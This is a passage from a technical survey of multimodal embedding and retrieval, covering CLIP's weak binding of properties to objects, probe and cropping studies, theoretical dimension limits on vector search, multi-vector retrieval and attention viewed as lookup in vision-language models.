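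CLIP's scores on SugarCrepe depend on the type of change. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) reports that a small CLIP scored 80 per cent when the wrong caption replaced something, 73 when it added something and 62 when it swapped two things. *BindCLIP* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 78.4 per cent overall and 62.3 on swapped properties for one of the largest CLIP models. It also describes a shortcut that the balancing had missed. Wrong captions that add something are nearly always longer than the right ones, and only 35 of those pairs have captions of equal length. A model that prefers short captions therefore gets most of those pairs right without using the picture.

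### Newer models on a stricter test

Developers of recent embedding models don't always report results on such tests. None of the 37 benchmarks in *Clipstral*'s main comparison swaps properties between objects. The closest evidence is in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues, 2026), which tested SigLIP 2, Google's successor to SigLIP, and Perception Encoder, the Meta dual encoder that beat Clipstral at classifying images.

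The test uses computer-made scenes of simple shapes, with 1,000 puzzles each on colour, size, material and quantity. Each puzzle has two pictures that differ only in the swapped property and two captions made of the same words, so a model can't gain points by noticing that an object is missing. The models' average group scores ran from 1.4 for CLIP to 8.5 for the smaller Perception Encoder, all below the 16.7 expected from random scores. Scores fall below chance when a model rates one picture slightly higher for both captions, or one caption slightly higher for both pictures, so that its choice doesn't change when it should.

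The larger versions did not do clearly better. The large SigLIP 2 scored 4.8 and the small one 4.5, while the large Perception Encoder scored 3.8 and the small one 8.5. Simple shapes on a plain background don't look much like web photographs, so the scores may understate how well these models handle ordinary pictures.

### Information that the comparison loses

A failed comparison can mean that the vectors lack the information, or that they hold it in a form the comparison doesn't use. Koishigarina and colleagues tested which was true with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's finished vectors. If a probe can identify the colour of the cube from an image's embedding, the embedding must contain that information in some form.

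Each kind of object had its own probes, trained on images and on captions with two objects each. The combinations of object and property in the test never appeared in training. The table gives accuracy on three sets of computer-generated scenes.

| | Simple shapes | Animals | Animals, property independent of position |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP choosing between the caption and its swap (guessing: 0.50) | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
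| Probe on image embeddings | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Probe on text embeddings | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Guessing, for the probes | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

As scenes gained more objects, the text probes stayed above 0.8, while the image probes fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6. In another test, each picture showed many green spheres and red cubes, and half of the pictures also contained one red sphere. An encoder that recorded only which colours and shapes were present would give both kinds of picture much the same vector, since both contain red objects and spheres. A probe on CLIP's image embeddings detected the red sphere more than 80 per cent of the time with up to 35 objects, but matching the pictures to captions did no better than chance.

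A toy example shows how both results can be true. Suppose the first two numbers of an embedding record which objects and properties are present, the text encoder stores which object has which property in the third number, and the image encoder stores this in the fourth.

| Item | Embedding | Cosine with the photograph | Text embedding after moving the third number to fourth place | New cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
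| photograph of the red car and blue dog | (1, 1, 0, 1) | | | |
| true caption | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0.67 | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| swapped caption | (1, 1, −1, 0) | 0.67 | (1, 1, 0, −1) | 0.33 |

A probe can recover the pairing from any of these vectors, but the cosine doesn't reflect it, because the number that encodes the pairing in one vector is always multiplied by a zero in the other. A linear map can move a number from one position to another in this way.

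Koishigarina and colleagues trained such a map on CLIP's text embeddings, using swapped captions as wrong answers and leaving both encoders unchanged. Accuracy at choosing between the caption and its swap rose from 0.58 to 0.95 on the simple shapes, and to 0.97 and 0.94 on the two sets of animals. If the text vectors had held only the objects and properties mentioned, without their pairings, a caption and its swap would have had the same vector, and no map could have separated them.

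As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to register which properties were present without linking them to objects. Probes on those encoders should have failed, but they reached 0.66 on images and 0.85 on text, so a high probe score does not by itself prove binding. The gains from the linear map were smaller on photographs. Accuracy on SugarCrepe's swaps rose from 0.62 to 0.74 with a map trained on photographs from SugarCrepe's source collection, and to 0.68 with one trained on web pictures. The map slightly worsened classification of single-object pictures.

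### Matching regions to phrases

Miranda and colleagues also changed the comparison without retraining, but in a different way. Their program cuts each picture into many overlapping crops. It splits the caption into phrases, such as "black cat" and "white dog", and keeps the full caption as well. It embeds every crop and phrase with the ordinary encoders, finds the best-matching crop for each phrase, and averages the scores of those matches. The table gives group scores on their test of simple shapes.

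| Model | Whole picture against whole caption | With crops and phrases | Crops and phrases, colour only | Crops and phrases, size only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.4 | 24.9 | 76.5 | 4.7 |
| Perception Encoder, small | 8.5 | 44.7 | 91.3 | 16.9 |
| Perception Encoder, large | 3.8 | 52.9 | 97.4 | 6.7 |
| SigLIP 2, small | 4.5 | 47.6 | 94.9 | 7.1 |
| SigLIP 2, large | 4.8 | 56.4 | 96.2 | 18.1 |

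Swapped colours became easy, and so did swapped materials for the two large models. Size and quantity stayed hard, probably because a crop around one object shows neither. A cube fills its crop whether it is large or small, and a crop of one sphere doesn't show how many spheres there are.

Cropping the picture seems essential. *ABE-CLIP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a blue scooter stands in front of a green vintage car. CLIP scores "blue vintage car" above "green vintage car" for the whole photograph, so splitting the caption without cropping the picture still gives the wrong answer. A crop of just the car has only one colour to match. Song and colleagues compared each word with each small square of the picture, using vectors the encoder had already computed for the whole picture, and this did worse than ordinary CLIP on SugarCrepe. Their method measured whether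 some region matched a word, and it let both captions use the same region.

The success of cropping is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that a single vector already holds the pairing, because the program computes many new vectors, each from a simpler picture. When Miranda and colleagues trained a small network to compare the stored vectors of a picture's squares with those of a caption's words, it did much better on the simple shapes than cosine similarity. The same kind of network gave no improvement when it had only the two final embeddings. This conflicts with the success of Koishigarina and colleagues' linear map, though they trained and tested that map on the same type of scene.

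Cropping also makes search require more storage and computation. If a system stores 50 crops of each photograph, a million photographs require 50 million vectors, and every query needs several lookups. A practical system would probably keep the ordinary search and use crops only to reorder the top results, as text search engines do with rerankers.

### What contrastive training pays for binding

Lo proves that a dual encoder could in principle bind properties to objects. For scenes of limited size, images and captions can be placed so that every image scores higher with its own caption than with any swapped caption. (How many objects a vector of a given length can handle is a separate question.) The failure to bind must then come from something else, and Lo's main candidate is the training signal.

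The argument takes any scoring method S and builds a version of it, S̄, that ignores pairing. S̄ gives every arrangement of the same words the average of their scores. Training compares each right caption with a wrong one, and the loss for that comparison is log(1 + e^−m), where m is the right caption's lead. Lo proves that

loss(S̄) − loss(S) ≤ (π + π′) log 2 + e^−(Δ − 2R)

The left side is the total gain that training can get from binding. On the right, π is the share of comparisons in which the wrong caption is the swap of the right one, and π′ is the share in which an unrelated caption uses the same words. Δ is the smallest margin by which the right caption outscores captions with different words, and R is the largest difference in score between captions with the same words. If captions with different words are easy to reject, Δ is large and the last term is close to zero.

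When the wrong caption has different words, S̄ does about as well as S. When the wrong caption is a swap, S̄ gives a tie, so m is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Binding can reduce the loss by at most that much, and only in those comparisons. If swaps make up one comparison in 10,000 and the other terms are negligible, binding lowers the average loss by at most 0.00007. Web captions rarely come with their own swaps, so the real share of swaps is probably tiny.

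Getting binding backwards also adds little to the training loss. Suppose a model scores the true caption 3 points above the swapped one. Reversing this preference would raise the loss on that comparison from 0.05 to 3.05, but if only one comparison in 10,000 involves a swap, the average loss would rise by only 0.0003. Small accidents of training could therefore leave a model that prefers the wrong caption, which may help to explain results below chance.

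Lo's formula uses one wrong caption at a time, while CLIP compared each photograph with 32,767, which gives more chances of including a swap. But two captions in a batch will seldom use the same words for different scenes unless someone adds swaps on purpose. More data of the same kind would not raise the share of swaps either, which weakens the hope that scale alone will produce binding. With unlimited capacity and perfect training, the best possible scorer does bind, as the structure view's mathematics also implies, but training pushes a model only very weakly toward it.

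Lo also tested whether the need to keep paraphrases close together prevents binding. A neutral text lists a caption's words without pairing them. If the caption's embedding has a cosine of 1 − δ with the neutral text's embedding, the two are √(2δ) apart. The swapped caption's embedding is at most that far from the neutral text's, so the embeddings of the caption and its swap are at most 2√(2δ) apart. Because an image embedding has length 1, the true caption's score can't exceed the swap's by more than that distance.

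Across the text encoders of 18 deployed models, including versions of CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2, the swapped captions were only 25 to 35 per cent as far apart as this bound allows. For the smallest CLIP, the distance was 0.24 against a bound of 0.94. These models could separate swaps much further without moving paraphrases further apart. The highest figure, 35 per cent, was for NegCLIP, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues made by training CLIP further with reordered captions as wrong answers.

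One of Lo's limits applies, regardless of training, to encoders that combine the vectors of a phrase's parts into a vector for the phrase, then combine phrase vectors in the same way. If each phrase has two parts, every extra level of nesting halves the difference that a swap makes to the final vector. In simulations with 512-number vectors, the size used by the smaller CLIP models, swaps were detectable down to two levels of nesting. Lo's formula gives three levels for the 3,072-number vectors of Gemini Embedding 2. An encoder that works differently could avoid this limit.

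### Excluded objects and written words

Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Similarity Is Not Logic* that CLIP, given a search such as "umbrella and no person", tends to return pictures with people in them. For many kinds of object, they paired a photograph containing the object with one that didn't, and checked which scored higher against "no" followed by the object's name. The photograph without the object scored higher only 11.2 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. On the same test, six versions of CLIP that had been trained further in ways meant to help with such queries or with word order got between 9.3 and 19.0 per cent.

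CLIP's score for a query about two objects was close to the average of its scores for each object alone, whatever words joined them. For "neither an umbrella nor a person", photographs with neither object never had the highest average score. The word "no" does change the text embedding, and the change is similar from one object to another, but it is too small to reverse the ranking. When Alshehri and colleagues amplified this change, the photograph without the object scored highest about 66 per cent of the time. Amplification did not help with "neither", because "neither" and "nor" shifted the embedding in the wrong direction.

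Their remedy resembles the way keyword engines exclude a word. A program splits the query into objects, uses CLIP only to estimate the probability p that each object is present, and replaces p with 1 − p for an excluded object. This raised the figure from 11.2 to 88.7 per cent. The method works only if the program can parse the query, and they tested it with one or two objects at a time.

Writing inside a picture causes a related mistake. In 2021, OpenAI researchers attached a paper label reading "iPod" to an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Web captions probably often repeat the words in a picture, so training would reward matching the two. The score does not reflect that the word is on the label and the object behind it is a fruit. The same sensitivity to writing can be useful, because it lets CLIP find screenshots of documents from a typed query.

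### Small details

Binding tests usually show a few large objects. In *Clipstral*, Mistral's researchers describe a test they built for details that occupy a tiny part of a picture, called V\*-classification. Its 191 photographs average 2,246 by 1,583 pixels. Each comes with one true caption and up to three false ones that each change one detail. An illustration of the format shows a view of the Seine in Paris, where the true caption describes a bridge with golden statues and the false caption describes the statues as white.

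| | Whole photograph | Crop around the detail |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.6 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 45.5 | 68.1 |
| MetaCLIP 2-H | 45.0 | 61.3 |
| Clipstral | 40.3 | 67.5 |
| Guessing | 36.0 | 36.0 |

On whole photographs, every model scored within 10 points of chance. Clipstral's lead of 4.3 points equals about eight pictures. When the researchers replaced the photographs with grey squares, all the models scored close to chance, so the captions alone revealed little about the right answer. Some of the models cut long captions short, sometimes before the word that matters, but Clipstral and the Qwen models do not.

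Clipstral divides a photograph of that size into about 4,500 squares and reduces them to one vector of 1,024 numbers, so the colour of a distant statue has to share that vector with everything else in the scene. Cropping removes most of the rest of the scene and raises the scores of Clipstral and Qwen by more than 20 points. The models still get about a third of the cropped pictures wrong, so the size of the detail explains only part of the failure.

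### Faults of training or of the shared space

Someone who thinks image search works just like text search can reply that all these failures come from the models' training, and that a shared space could do better. Lo's existence proof supports this, and so does NegCLIP, which raised accuracy on ARO's relations from 63 to 81 per cent and on SugarCrepe's swaps from 62 to 75. When Koishigarina and colleagues fine-tuned all of CLIP on their artificial scenes, it distinguished captions from their swapped versions every time.

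The arithmetic also allows a query to exclude an object, but CLIP's text encoder doesn't produce the kind of vector this requires. If one number in the embedding stands for umbrellas and another for people, a query vector of (1, −1) scores 1 against a photograph of an umbrella alone and 0 against a photograph of both.

But attempts to fix training have had modest success outside their training conditions. Hsieh and colleagues found that training with altered captions improved scores much less on SugarCrepe than on the older, flawed tests. Miranda and colleagues found that retraining the encoders helped on tests similar to the training data, but not reliably on their artificial scenes. For exclusion, the retrained versions remained far below chance. So the reply is convincing for two objects and two colours, where developers know which wrong captions to add. It is weaker for language in general,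 because nobody can list every way to rearrange the words of a sentence.

Text search has a milder version of the same problem. In the pizza-box test, embedding models built from strong language models often place a caption with one false property closer than a true paraphrase. The analogy therefore holds in that both kinds of search can rank an item highly because it contains the right elements.

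The results best fit the use view, which predicted that a vector might hold a pairing that the score does not reflect. Probes found such pairings in CLIP's embeddings, at least for scenes with a few simple objects. A defender of the structure view can still attribute the score's failure to the lack of swapped captions, and Lo's bound makes that a much better defence than a general appeal to scarce data. The sceptics were right about CLIP's score, but a probe could not have recovered the cube's colour from the embeddings of a purely associative model.

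## How many distinctions one vector can hold

An embedding model that matched every colour to the right object could still be unable to return some sets of results. Suppose four photographs have two-number embeddings scaled to length 1, so that they lie on a circle in the order A, B, C, D. The query's vector lies on the same circle, and the two photographs nearest to it are always next to each other, so no query can return A and C as its top two results. If A and C are the two photographs taken in Paris, a search for Paris will fail however well the model recognises the city. A third number solves the problem, because the four points can then sit at the corners of a triangular pyramid, and a query can point between any two of them.

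*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit of this kind for vectors with any number of dimensions. The paper is about text, but the proof uses only the vectors, so it also applies to embeddings of photographs.

### The proof

Let C(n, k) be the number of different sets of k items in a collection of n, which is 6 for pairs among four photographs. Weller and colleagues require that every such set has a query that returns it with room to spare, meaning that the lowest-scoring right item leads the highest-scoring wrong one by at least 2γ. The number of dimensions d, which is the length of the vectors, must then satisfy

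d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

To see why, take two of the sets, such as {A, B} and {A, C}, with query vectors u and w. B belongs only to the first set and C only to the second, so B outscores C by at least 2γ with query u, and C outscores B by at least 2γ with query w. Scores are inner products, so adding the two gaps gives (u − w) · (b − c) ≥ 4γ, where b and c are the vectors of B and C. Since b and c have length 1, b − c has length at most 2. An inner product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so u − w has length at least 2γ. The same argument works for any two sets, so all the query vectors are at least 2γ apart.

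The balls of radius γ around the query vectors don't overlap, and since every query vector has length 1, they all fit inside one large ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, a ball's volume is proportional to its radius to the power d, so the large ball has room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d = (1 + 1/γ)^d small ones. There is one small ball for each set, so C(n, k) can't be larger than this, and taking logarithms gives the formula.

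Weller and colleagues use γ = 0.1, a lead of 0.2, which they consider roughly standard for existing models. At that value, each extra dimension multiplies the possible number of sets by at most 11. A million items can form about 2.8 × 10⁵³ sets of 10, or about 11 to the power 51.3, so the vectors need at least 52 dimensions.

| Items in the collection | Sets of 2 | Sets of 10 | Sets of 100 | Sets of 1,000 |
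|---|---|---|---|---|
| a million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| a billion | 17 | 81 | 713 | 6,177 |

Gemini Embedding 2, with 3,072 numbers, has too few for all the sets of 1,000 from a million items.

### How large the lead can be

The figure of 3,296 dimensions is less worrying than it looks, because it requires a lead that is impossible at any vector length. *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows that if every set of k items must be retrievable from a much larger collection, the lead can't exceed about 1/√k, which is 0.2 for sets of 25 and 0.03 for sets of 1,000. At the largest lead possible for sets of 1,000, the formula gives about 1,900 dimensions instead of 3,296.

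About 2k dimensions are enough for a collection of any size if any lead will do, but the lead can then be extremely small. For pairs from a million items, one standard construction with five dimensions guarantees a lead of only about 4 × 10⁻²⁶, by a formula in Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, and rounding the stored numbers would erase a lead that small.

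Bangachev and colleagues also prove that when the lead is close to the largest possible, the required vector length is proportional to k × log(n/k). For a given k, each thousandfold increase in the collection therefore adds about the same amount to the vector length, which helps to explain how vectors of about a thousand numbers can serve billions of items. The proof does not determine the constant of proportionality precisely enough to tell whether 3,072 numbers would suffice for every set of 1,000 from a million.

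### Vectors without a model

The bound gives a minimum, and real systems may need more. To estimate how much more, Weller and colleagues gave every document and query its own random vector, then adjusted the vectors directly, without a language model, until each query returned its two documents. They repeated this with more documents until it failed.

Vectors with 4 dimensions could cover every pair of documents in a collection of 10, those with 20 dimensions in a collection of 120, and those with 45 dimensions in a collection of 626. Covering every pair among 100 documents took 19 dimensions, while the theoretical lower bound is 4. Extending a cubic curve fitted to these results far beyond the tested range gives a limit of 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 107 million for 3,072. Weller and colleagues conclude that even the longest vectors in use could not cover every pair in a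 web-sized collection.

Much of that limit came from the training loss. Weller and colleagues used the usual contrastive loss. When Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with SigLIP's yes-or-no loss, they needed about 5 dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents. They suggest this is because the yes-or-no loss, unlike the usual contrastive loss, is lowest exactly when a threshold separates right documents from wrong ones.

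### Who likes apples?

Weller and colleagues also built a test in ordinary language, called LIMIT. Each document is a profile listing nearly 50 things a person likes, in the form "Jon Durben likes Quokkas and Apples". Each of the 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing, and exactly two people do. The right answers all come from 46 people, because 46 people form 1,035 pairs, just enough to give each query a different pair. The full version adds 49,954 other profiles that match none of the queries.

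The table gives recall@2, the percentage of correct profiles that appear in the first two results, and recall@100, the same percentage for the first hundred. Guessing would give a recall@2 of 4.3 per cent on the small version.

| System | Numbers per vector | Recall@2, 46 profiles | Recall@2, 50,000 profiles | Recall@100, 50,000 profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4,096 | 19.0 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
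| Gemini Embedding | 3,072 | 33.7 | 1.6 | 10.0 |
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 54.3 | 3.0 | 18.9 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, several vectors per text | – | 83.5 | 23.1 | 54.8 |
| BM25 keyword search | – | 97.8 | 85.7 | 93.6 |

Keyword search does so well because the query and the profile use the same word. When Weller and colleagues replaced the words for things in the small version's profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by almost 90 per cent and most of the embedding models scored higher.

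The scores rise with the length of the vectors, as Weller and colleagues expected, but short vectors can't be the main reason the models fail. Their experiment without a model needed only 12 dimensions for 46 documents, and S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, point out that 5 are enough in principle for all of LIMIT. The models' vectors have hundreds of times as many dimensions.

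A long list may be particularly hard to represent in one vector. Suppose the 48 things in a profile had embeddings at right angles to one another and the profile's vector pointed equally towards all of them. Its score against each thing would be 1/√48, or about 0.14. Profiles without apples would score about 0 against "apples" on average, but some would score above 0.14 by chance, and adding profiles makes this more likely. For the same reason, a photograph of a crowded market would be hard to find by searching for one of the fifty objects in it.

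### Teaching a model to use the room

If the vectors can hold the distinctions, better training might fix the failure. Weller and colleagues trained a model on similar profiles with different things in them, and recall@10 rose only from near zero to 2.8 per cent. S and colleagues split LIMIT's own questions at random into training and test sets, and raised it from about 1 to about 40 per cent. However, the model's recall@100 on ordinary web search fell by more than 40 per cent.

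Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, tested whether searches fail because the vectors can't hold enough distinctions or because models don't learn to produce the right query vectors. They used 20 collections, including LIMIT and sets of real questions. They kept the stored document vectors fixed and used the known correct documents to compute a vector for each query that ranked those documents as high as possible. These query vectors recovered at least 95 per cent of the correct documents on nearly all the collections, even with a small model whose vectors have 768 numbers. Query vectors from trained models rarely recovered more than 50 per cent, and often recovered less than 25 per cent.

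The ceiling of 95 per cent is easier to reach than it sounds, because with hundreds of adjustable numbers and a handful of right documents, a suitable query vector will usually exist even if the document vectors are poorly arranged. Finding that vector from the query's words is harder. On a set of collections where matching questions to documents takes reasoning, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model given further training found 98 per cent of the right documents for its training queries and 25 per cent for new ones. On LIMIT it learned the training queries perfectly but scored 6.8 per cent on new ones, although its training had included every right profile.

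Wikum and colleagues also construct an artificial task that a small network could do perfectly but that is practically impossible to learn from averages over the training data, which is roughly how gradient descent learns. A program that examines individual examples can solve the same task quickly, so the result does not show that real search tasks are hard in this way. Wang and colleagues likewise attribute the limits of embedding search mainly to learning rather than geometry.

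Longer vectors still help on familiar tasks. Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, trained 13 text encoders of different sizes with vectors of 32 to 28,672 numbers. On web search, which resembled the training data, error fell steadily as the vectors got longer, but by less and less. Results were less predictable on legal questions and on finding scientific papers from descriptions, and longer vectors did worse on some tasks.

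### The sets people ask for

Users don't need a search system to return every possible set of documents, but Weller and colleagues point out that they can ask for unusual sets by joining two conditions. Their example is QUEST, a collection of 325,000 documents and 3,357 queries with 20 right answers each. The queries cover almost none of the roughly 7 × 10⁹¹ possible sets of 20, but they include combinations such as "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels". Someone searching photographs might similarly ask for pictures of either a wedding or a flooded kitchen.

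People mostly search for things that have something in common, and training already places such things close together. But the right answers to some real questions are far apart. *Beyond Single Embeddings* (2025) tested four embedding models on questions with several right documents and found that the models did worse when those documents were unlike one another. It proposes producing several query vectors one after another, so that each can find a different kind of answer. In the example of the wedding and the kitchen, two ordinary searches would be enough.

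### Several vectors per item

GTE-ModernColBERT keeps a short vector for every token of a text instead of one vector for the whole text. To score a document, it finds the document vector closest to each query vector and adds up the similarity scores, a method called late interaction. In the idealised profile above, the vector for "apples" would match the query with a score of 1 instead of 0.14, however many other things the person liked. S and colleagues trained a model of this type on LIMIT and raised its recall@10 from 40 to 98 per cent, with only about a 1 per cent loss on web search. *UIBK-Embedding* (2026) reports a recall@2 of 91.4 on the small version of LIMIT, 7.9 points above GTE-ModernColBERT.

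*Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) points out that earlier comparisons left open whether one long vector could perform as well as several short ones. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some tasks it can't. In these tasks, a document must meet all m of a query's conditions, but any of several options satisfies each condition. A single vector's length must grow exponentially with m to rank every right document first, while the total size of a set of vectors grows only like m⁶. However, the constants are so large that even with two conditions, the construction gives each document about 772 million vectors. The theorem therefore concerns growth and doesn't directly apply to the size of a practical system.

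More practical evidence comes from ANDOR, a test that Agarwal and colleagues built from the same kind of query. A query might ask for a garment that is black or cream, and denim or satin, and suitable for the office or the beach, and so on through seven to nine required categories. Only two of the 50,000 products qualify, and many others fail just one condition. Jina Embeddings v4 allows a fair comparison because the same network can output either one vector or several. After identical training, the multi-vector version found about twice as many of the right products in its first two results, and 62 per cent more in its first hundred.

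Using many vectors per item takes more storage and computation. For a collection of 57,638 documents, *UIBK-Embedding* stores 7.75 million vectors, about 134 per document. Rerankers, which process the query and the item together, avoid the bound because they don't have to fix the item's vector in advance. But they work only on a short list of candidates, so they can't recover a profile missing from that list. On the full LIMIT, the best single-vector model's first hundred results contained only 19 per cent of the right profiles.

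### Failing at sets, succeeding at items

Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 profiles of the small version and all 1,000 questions in one prompt, and it answered every question correctly. Gemini Embedding, a related model that has to fix each profile's vector before any question arrives, found 34 per cent of the right profiles in its first two results. A model can evidently identify what each person likes from the profiles and still be unable to return the right pair through a vector search. Similarly, a system might describe every photograph in an album correctly but have no query vector that retrieves the right two, so a failed search would be weak evidence that it had misunderstood either photograph.

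Success is equally hard to interpret. In the experiments without a model, vectors of about five numbers retrieved every correct pair, although they did not come from text and contained no information about people or apples.

The ANDOR results support the sceptics, who expected one vector to hold too few distinctions. But the models fail long before they reach the bound, so the bound explains little of today's failures. Killingback's results give the structure view some support, since longer vectors hold more distinctions, at least on familiar tasks. Wikum's experiment fits the use view best, because a search of the same stored vectors can find 95 per cent of the right documents or fewer than half, depending on the query vector.

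## Whether models that answer in words work by search

An embedding model produces vectors for a separate program to compare, while a vision-language model writes an answer. The two often share parts. LLaVA-1.6, an open vision-language model, uses CLIP's image encoder, and Gemini Embedding 2 started from the weights of a model that writes text. The two kinds of model can still behave very differently, as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini Embedding did on the questions about the 46 profiles.

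The approximate-retrieval view implies that answering in words differs less from search than it seems to. Testing this requires tracing how the model processes a picture, up to the first word of its answer.

### How a picture enters a language model

CLIP reduces a photograph to one vector for search, while a vision-language model usually keeps many. In LLaVA and similar designs, the image encoder produces a vector for each square of the picture, and a projector like the one in Omni-Embed-Mini turns each vector into a token for the language model. These tokens come before the question.

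Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues point out in *Encoded but Unused* (2026) that, with this order, the picture's vectors can't depend on the question if each token can draw only on earlier ones. The vectors are the same whether the question is about the traffic light or the bus, just as a document's stored vector is the same for every query.

The projector can be very simple. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo and colleagues (2022) connected image encoders to GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, by training just a linear map between them. With this map, GPT-J could write captions and answer questions about pictures.

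They compared three image encoders: BEiT, trained without any language; NF-ResNet, trained on category labels; and CLIP, trained on captions. All three passed on properties equally well, such as whether an animal is large or small, but NF-ResNet and CLIP were better at passing on categories, such as whether it is a hippo or an elephant. A linear map can't do much to reorganise a space, so the image and text spaces must already have had much in common. The experiment that rotated "elephant" from one model into another also suggests this. But the map was fitted to captioned pictures, so the sceptics' objection to maps fitted on known pairs still applies.

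### Attention as a lookup

Inside the language model, attention moves information between tokens by a procedure that closely resembles search. For each token, three grids of learned weights produce a query, a key and a value. The layer takes the inner product of one token's query with the key of every token it can draw on, and turns the results into weights:

weight of token i = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / [exp(q · k₁ / √d) + exp(q · k₂ / √d) + …]

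Here q is the query, each k is a key, and d is the number of entries in each key. Dividing by √d has the same effect as a temperature. The layer then multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results.

Suppose a model is processing the question "What colour is the traffic light?" and the picture has only three squares. The keys have 64 numbers, so √d is 8. In the values, the first number stands for red and the second for green. (All the numbers are invented.)

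| Square | Query · key | Divided by 8 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| traffic light | 32 | 4 | 0.84 | (1, 0) |
| tree | 16 | 2 | 0.11 | (0, 1) |
| sky | 8 | 1 | 0.04 | (0, 0) |

The result is (0.84, 0.11), which is mostly the traffic light's red with a little of the tree's green. A search engine would have returned the traffic light's square as the top result, while attention returns a blend of all three squares. The model also computes the keys and values afresh for each picture, so the collection it searches is temporary. Each layer runs many of these lookups in parallel, in units called heads, and their results change the next layer's queries.

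Some attention heads do something close to ordinary image search. Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, gave models two pictures, with one point marked in the first and four candidate points in the second, and asked which candidate matched. The image encoder processes each picture separately, so the language model must do any comparison. Zhang traced the comparison to 32 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B and 16 in InternVL3.5-8B, where tokens from the second picture send queries to the first. Scrambling or evening out these heads' attention to the first picture lowered accuracy by up to 32 points, while doing the same to other heads lowered it by at most 7.

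Zhang then trained only the weights that produce these heads' queries and keys, about 0.02 per cent of the model's parameters. Accuracy at matching the same part on two different objects, such as the left legs of two animals, rose by 25 to 28 points. Similarly, in the text search experiments with fixed document vectors, much of the failure came from the queries.

### Choosing the next word

The last layer also has the form of a search. It takes one vector, h, from the final position in the text and compares it with a stored vector u for every token in the vocabulary. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, write this step for LLaVA as an inner product, after rescaling h, followed by the conversion of scores to probabilities that CLIP also uses:

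probability of token v = exp(uᵥ · h) / [the same term added up over the whole vocabulary]

| | CLIP classifying a photograph | A language model choosing a token |
|---|---|---|
| Vector to match | the photograph's embedding | h, which depends on the picture, the question and the answer so far |
| Candidates | the labels that the user typed | every token in the vocabulary |
| Candidates' vectors | computed by the text encoder | a fixed table learned in training |
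| Score | cosine, multiplied by 100 | inner product |
| Next step | none | the chosen token joins the input and the model runs again |

The first and last rows matter most. CLIP gives a photograph the same vector whatever the user wants to know about it, while h changes with the question. Because the model runs again after each token, the answer doesn't have to exist in advance. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token answers, too many for any system to store a vector for each. Writing the answer also gives a model a way to pair properties with objects, which a single score doesn't. After "a red", the next lookup can favour "car" over "dog", and after "a red car and a blue", it can favour "dog".

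Researchers can also apply the output layer to the vectors of a picture's squares, as An and colleagues did with text embeddings. Takishita and colleagues did this for parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear, and scored how high the part's name ranked. The scores averaged 0.8 or more on a scale that compresses differences among low ranks. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 0.8 is about eighth place. A square showing an ear therefore has "ear" among its nearest words, even without a question about ears.

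### What the layers add

If the language model only looked things up, it could do little with poor image vectors. Takishita and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5, BakLLaVA and TinyLLaVA, which all use CLIP's image encoder. They blocked attention between the squares showing a body part and the rest of the picture, so the vectors for an ear, for example, could no longer include information from the rest of the cat.

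Blocking it in the language model alone made little difference, because CLIP had already put most of the information into the squares' vectors. Blocking it in both networks made most parts hard to identify. Blocking it in CLIP alone did much less harm, because the language model used the other squares to rebuild most of what was missing, which a nearest-neighbour lookup over fixed vectors can't do. Their test shows which words are readable from the squares, but it doesn't show whether the model would use them in an answer.

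Other results suggest that the layers also lose information. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that the language model refines the visual information it receives, but that some of the visual information inside it makes perception worse. In *When Depth Is Better Told Than Shown* (2026), a simple probe read distances from Qwen3-VL's first language layer with an average error of 0.074, but the error grew to 0.907 by the last layer. The information may still have been there in a more complicated form, because the model did use depth when the researchers supplied it in a simpler form.

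Some questions need one lookup to finish before the next can begin. A model has to identify the person in a photograph before it can recall when they were born. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues) calls this a two-hop problem and argues that it explains why many vision-language models recall facts less well than the language models inside them. When the question is in text, the model needs only the second step, because the question already contains the name.

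### Ranking by embedding and ranking by reading

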